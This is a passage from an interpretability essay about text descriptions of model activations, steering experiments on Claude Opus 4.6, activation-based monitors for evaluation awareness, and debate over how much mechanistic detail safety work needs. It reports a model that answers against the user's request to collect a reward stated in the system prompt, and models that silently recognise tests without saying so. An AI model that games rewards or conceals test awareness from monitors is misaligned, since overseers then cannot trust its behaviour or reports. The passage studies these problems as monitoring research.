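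A single description may therefore combine several grains, such as a theme, a person's name and an exact quotation, and these parts aren't equally trustworthy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions with the text the model was reading and found that statements about themes were right more often than specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

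Denamganaï tested the difference more directly with one published autoencoder, using the autoencoder's own reconstructor to measure which description best fitted an activation. The true description fitted better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It fitted better than a fluent alternative with one false claim only 60.2% of the time (n = 35, standard error 6.7 points), which is barely distinguishable from guessing. The reconstructor's scores were based on comparison with the actual activation, which a human reader couldn't make. The descriptions identified the right activation but were poor evidence for their finer claims.

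All these comparisons concern what the text was about. We can't check a statement about a model's plans in the same way, so we need interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference, Δ:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed one couplet with "rabbit". When the researchers replaced the rabbit, its habit and its carrots in the description with a mouse, a house and cheese, the steering succeeded about half the time. The most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

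In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. Steering it with a description in which "penalty" replaced "reward" produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. This result is more convincing than the rhyme because the edit didn't mention odd numbers, so promoting the words in the description couldn't by itself explain the change.

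These experiments show that something in the descriptions corresponds to a cause. To test the grain, we should edit one statement at a time. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and its descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Suppose a description also places the user in Moscow. If "Russian speaker" is the proportional cause, replacing Moscow with another Russian city should not change the language of the answer, but replacing "Russian" with "Spanish" should. The first edit tests whether being a Russian speaker is enough in Yablo's sense, and the second tests whether something more general would also be enough.

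The formula above rescales every edit to the same size, so even a trivial rewording would produce a large push. For this purpose, we should keep each edit's natural size and compare it with a paraphrase that doesn't change the meaning. An edit may still fail because the reconstructor translated it badly, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a check in the opposite direction. It keeps a list of candidate concepts fixed, swaps the model's internal state and tests whether the ranking of the concepts changes accordingly. A causal claim based on text needs both this check, which shows whether the readout follows the state, and edits to the description, which show whether the state affects the output.

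Text descriptions of activations can already serve as limited monitors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description implied that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing tests. The share of transcripts flagged was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its output.

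Flagging a transcript when any of 50 token descriptions raises an alarm makes the result sensitive to small error rates. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 5% of transcripts would have at least one. At a 1% chance, 39% would. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

Claims that something is absent are harder to support with text descriptions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that descriptions can be incomplete as well as wrong, and an omission leaves nothing for a reader to check.

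### How much detail does safety work need?

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving practical problems and measuring progress on them. According to *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the reasoning behind this approach is that researchers can use light tools such as steering and probes to detect hidden goals or emergent misalignment without a complete account of the model.

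Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly at a full account of models' mechanisms. It now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, and research that describes models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may become less effective for catching problems. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate monitors that inspect activations directly. Another reason is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

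The persona and omelette experiments support the pragmatic view for causal claims, because in both, researchers found a useful cause without explaining most of the model. Probes support the same view for monitoring. In both cases, a list of every neuron would have been no more useful to the person who had to act on the result.

Those who want more detail can reply that assurance is a different task. A developer may need to know that a model has no dangerous mechanism, including any that no test has triggered. Even repeated success at finding known problems doesn't show this unless we have reason to think unknown problems would be equally easy to find.

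Researchers do not all agree on how far away a detailed account is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

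If this holds for language models, detailed explanations will take much less effort than most researchers have assumed, and the case for relying on light tools will be weaker. Understanding neurons would still not be enough to rule out mechanisms. Explaining 99% of the neurons in a layer of 14,336 leaves about 143 unexplained, and we would need a bound on what those could do together.
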